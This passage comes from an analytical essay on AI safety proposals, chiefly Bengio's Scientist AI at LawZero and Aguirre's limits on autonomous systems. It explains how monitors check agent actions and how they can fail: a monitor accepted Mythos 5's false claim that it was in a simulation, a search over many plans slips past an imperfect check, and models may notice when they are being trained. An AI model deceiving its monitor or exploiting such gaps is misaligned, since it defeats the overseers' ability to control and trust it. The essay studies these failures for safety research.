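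It also has a limited scope. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, groups of interacting Predictors, and agents that use the Predictor as a component. They list what the sorting software must do but don't provide a finished method. They acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it can't express in words, which nobody would find by questioning it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. That describes the aim fairly but goes further than what the paper proves.

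### What LawZero has built

By late 2026, LawZero had published much more theory than working software. In July it released the safety argument and proposed experiments to test the argument's assumptions, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main components. In late November, LawZero's research page listed papers but no finished Scientist AI.

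In one of those papers, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal numbers while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could tell, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers have used during training. The researchers discuss whether a model might notice that it is being trained in this way. If so, developers would have another reason not to rely on a system's good behaviour during training.

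Bengio and colleagues planned from the beginning to adapt an existing frontier model to estimate the risks of other systems' actions, so that they would have something usable before the full design was ready. The adapted model would keep whatever it had learned from imitating people and from reinforcement learning, so the main safety argument wouldn't apply to it. For the argument to apply, LawZero would have to train a new model from scratch.

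Either version may be most useful for checking what agents do. An agent would propose an action, Scientist AI would estimate its chance of causing harm, and software would block it if that chance was too high. This could help with the problem Anthropic found when its monitor reviewed Mythos 5's attack and accepted the model's statement that it was in a simulation. Scientist AI is supposed to record such a statement only as something the agent wrote, then estimate from other evidence whether it's true. No published test shows that it can do this at the level of a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues say that the checking system must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

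### Putting the tool in a loop

Bengio and colleagues accept that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by running it in a loop, as developers did with language models. They expect the safety check to block dangerous answers, and say that laws and security would have to deal with people who try to bypass it.

This check could work well while a responsible organisation runs the system, but it offers little protection if somebody steals or publishes the model, because it is separate software that a new owner can remove. LawZero also intends to move carefully from tools to agents itself. It describes "agentic extensions" of the Predictor as part of its current research, and the safety argument doesn't yet cover them.

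Aguirre deals with the problem by defining a system as passive only if it would still be very limited in its ability to act after a modest modification. That closes the loophole, but very few capable general systems then count as passive, since adding a loop is a modest modification. People put GPT-4 in loops as early as 2023, and the results were poor mostly because the model made too many mistakes. Better models made the same kind of loop effective. Aguirre concedes that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others. He suggests training models with a deliberately weak ability to plan, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either would make a safer product, though many customers want help with those questions.

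### Asking for a plan

Even without a loop, a system that designs plans may have to search for them, and search can find plans that nobody wanted. Yudkowsky made this objection to Karnofsky in 2012, and Bengio and colleagues partly accept it. They write that asking Scientist AI for plans could bring back the dangers of instrumental goals, even though nobody trained it with a reward.

In the 2026 design, any search for actions takes place in separate code that people can read. That code proposes actions, and the Predictor estimates what each would cause. A safety check that is reliable on a single plan can still fail when the search considers many. Suppose the code considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful but look better than all the others. If the check wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000, and its mistakes are independent, there is a 63% chance that it approves at least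 one of them. In that case, the search will choose a harmful plan.

The designers' main defences are to average over many theories, set cautious limits, and refuse to answer when the estimate is too uncertain. These reduce the error rate, but the search can also grow. The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that the proposal doesn't adequately address what would happen if it succeeded, and that it would run into the same alignment failures as agents. That criticism seems right for a Scientist AI that people use to choose among huge numbers of plans. It is much weaker if the system answers questions about the world or checks one proposed action at a time.

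### What developers would have to give up

The proposals differ most in how much useful work they would prevent.

| Proposal | Where it draws the line | How others would check | What developers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's three properties | Strong autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Safety cases, audits and lawsuits | Expert general agents, until someone can guarantee control |
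| Aguirre's computing limits | 10^27 operations in total, 10^20 a second | Reports from chips and data centres | The largest and fastest systems of any kind |
| Tegmark's definition | No proof of control | A quantitative guarantee | Anything too complex to guarantee |
| Scientist AI | Training that rewards consequences | Inspection of the data and training | Learning by trial and error in the world |
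| EU AI Act | Broad ability, with extra duties for the most capable models | Documents, tests and computing records | Very little |

Aguirre thinks the loss would be surprisingly small. Training AlphaFold took only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, and scientists could do a lot with tools like it. OpenAI's October mathematics results, which mostly needed no action in the outside world, support him to some extent. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer, but argues that almost everyone would still benefit if humanity waited until AGI was safe. That is true only if the wait is short, because about 60 million people die each year, and after a ten-year delay AGI would come too late for roughly 600 million people. The delay could still be worth it if the danger is as great as he believes.

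Scientist AI's main disadvantage is that it would learn more slowly from experiments. It could suggest an experiment, and its developers could add the results to the training data for a later version, but it couldn't adjust itself after every attempt as a reinforcement learning agent does. This might matter a lot in robotics but little in mathematics.

Any such loss gives an advantage to a rival who ignores the rules, which is Gwern's argument about competition. Aguirre replies that nobody would win that race, because the winner couldn't control its own system. He thinks the United States and China must each reach this conclusion for themselves, then sign an agreement they can verify through the chips. The United States could pause first, and resume if other countries refused to join. His reply works for governments that share his view of the danger, but a government that expects to keep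 control of its AI would still have a reason to cheat. He therefore wants limits that inspectors can measure.

Bengio and colleagues also think only global coordination can end the race. They hope countries will agree more easily if a safer system can provide most of the benefits. Most of the benefits may not be enough in a war or a financial market, where a small advantage can determine who wins. But a system for checking agents doesn't have to replace them. Companies that already pay engineers to review an agent's work might buy an automatic check because it was cheaper, even without a treaty or ban. LawZero would have to build a model as capable as the agents it checks before it could sell them one.
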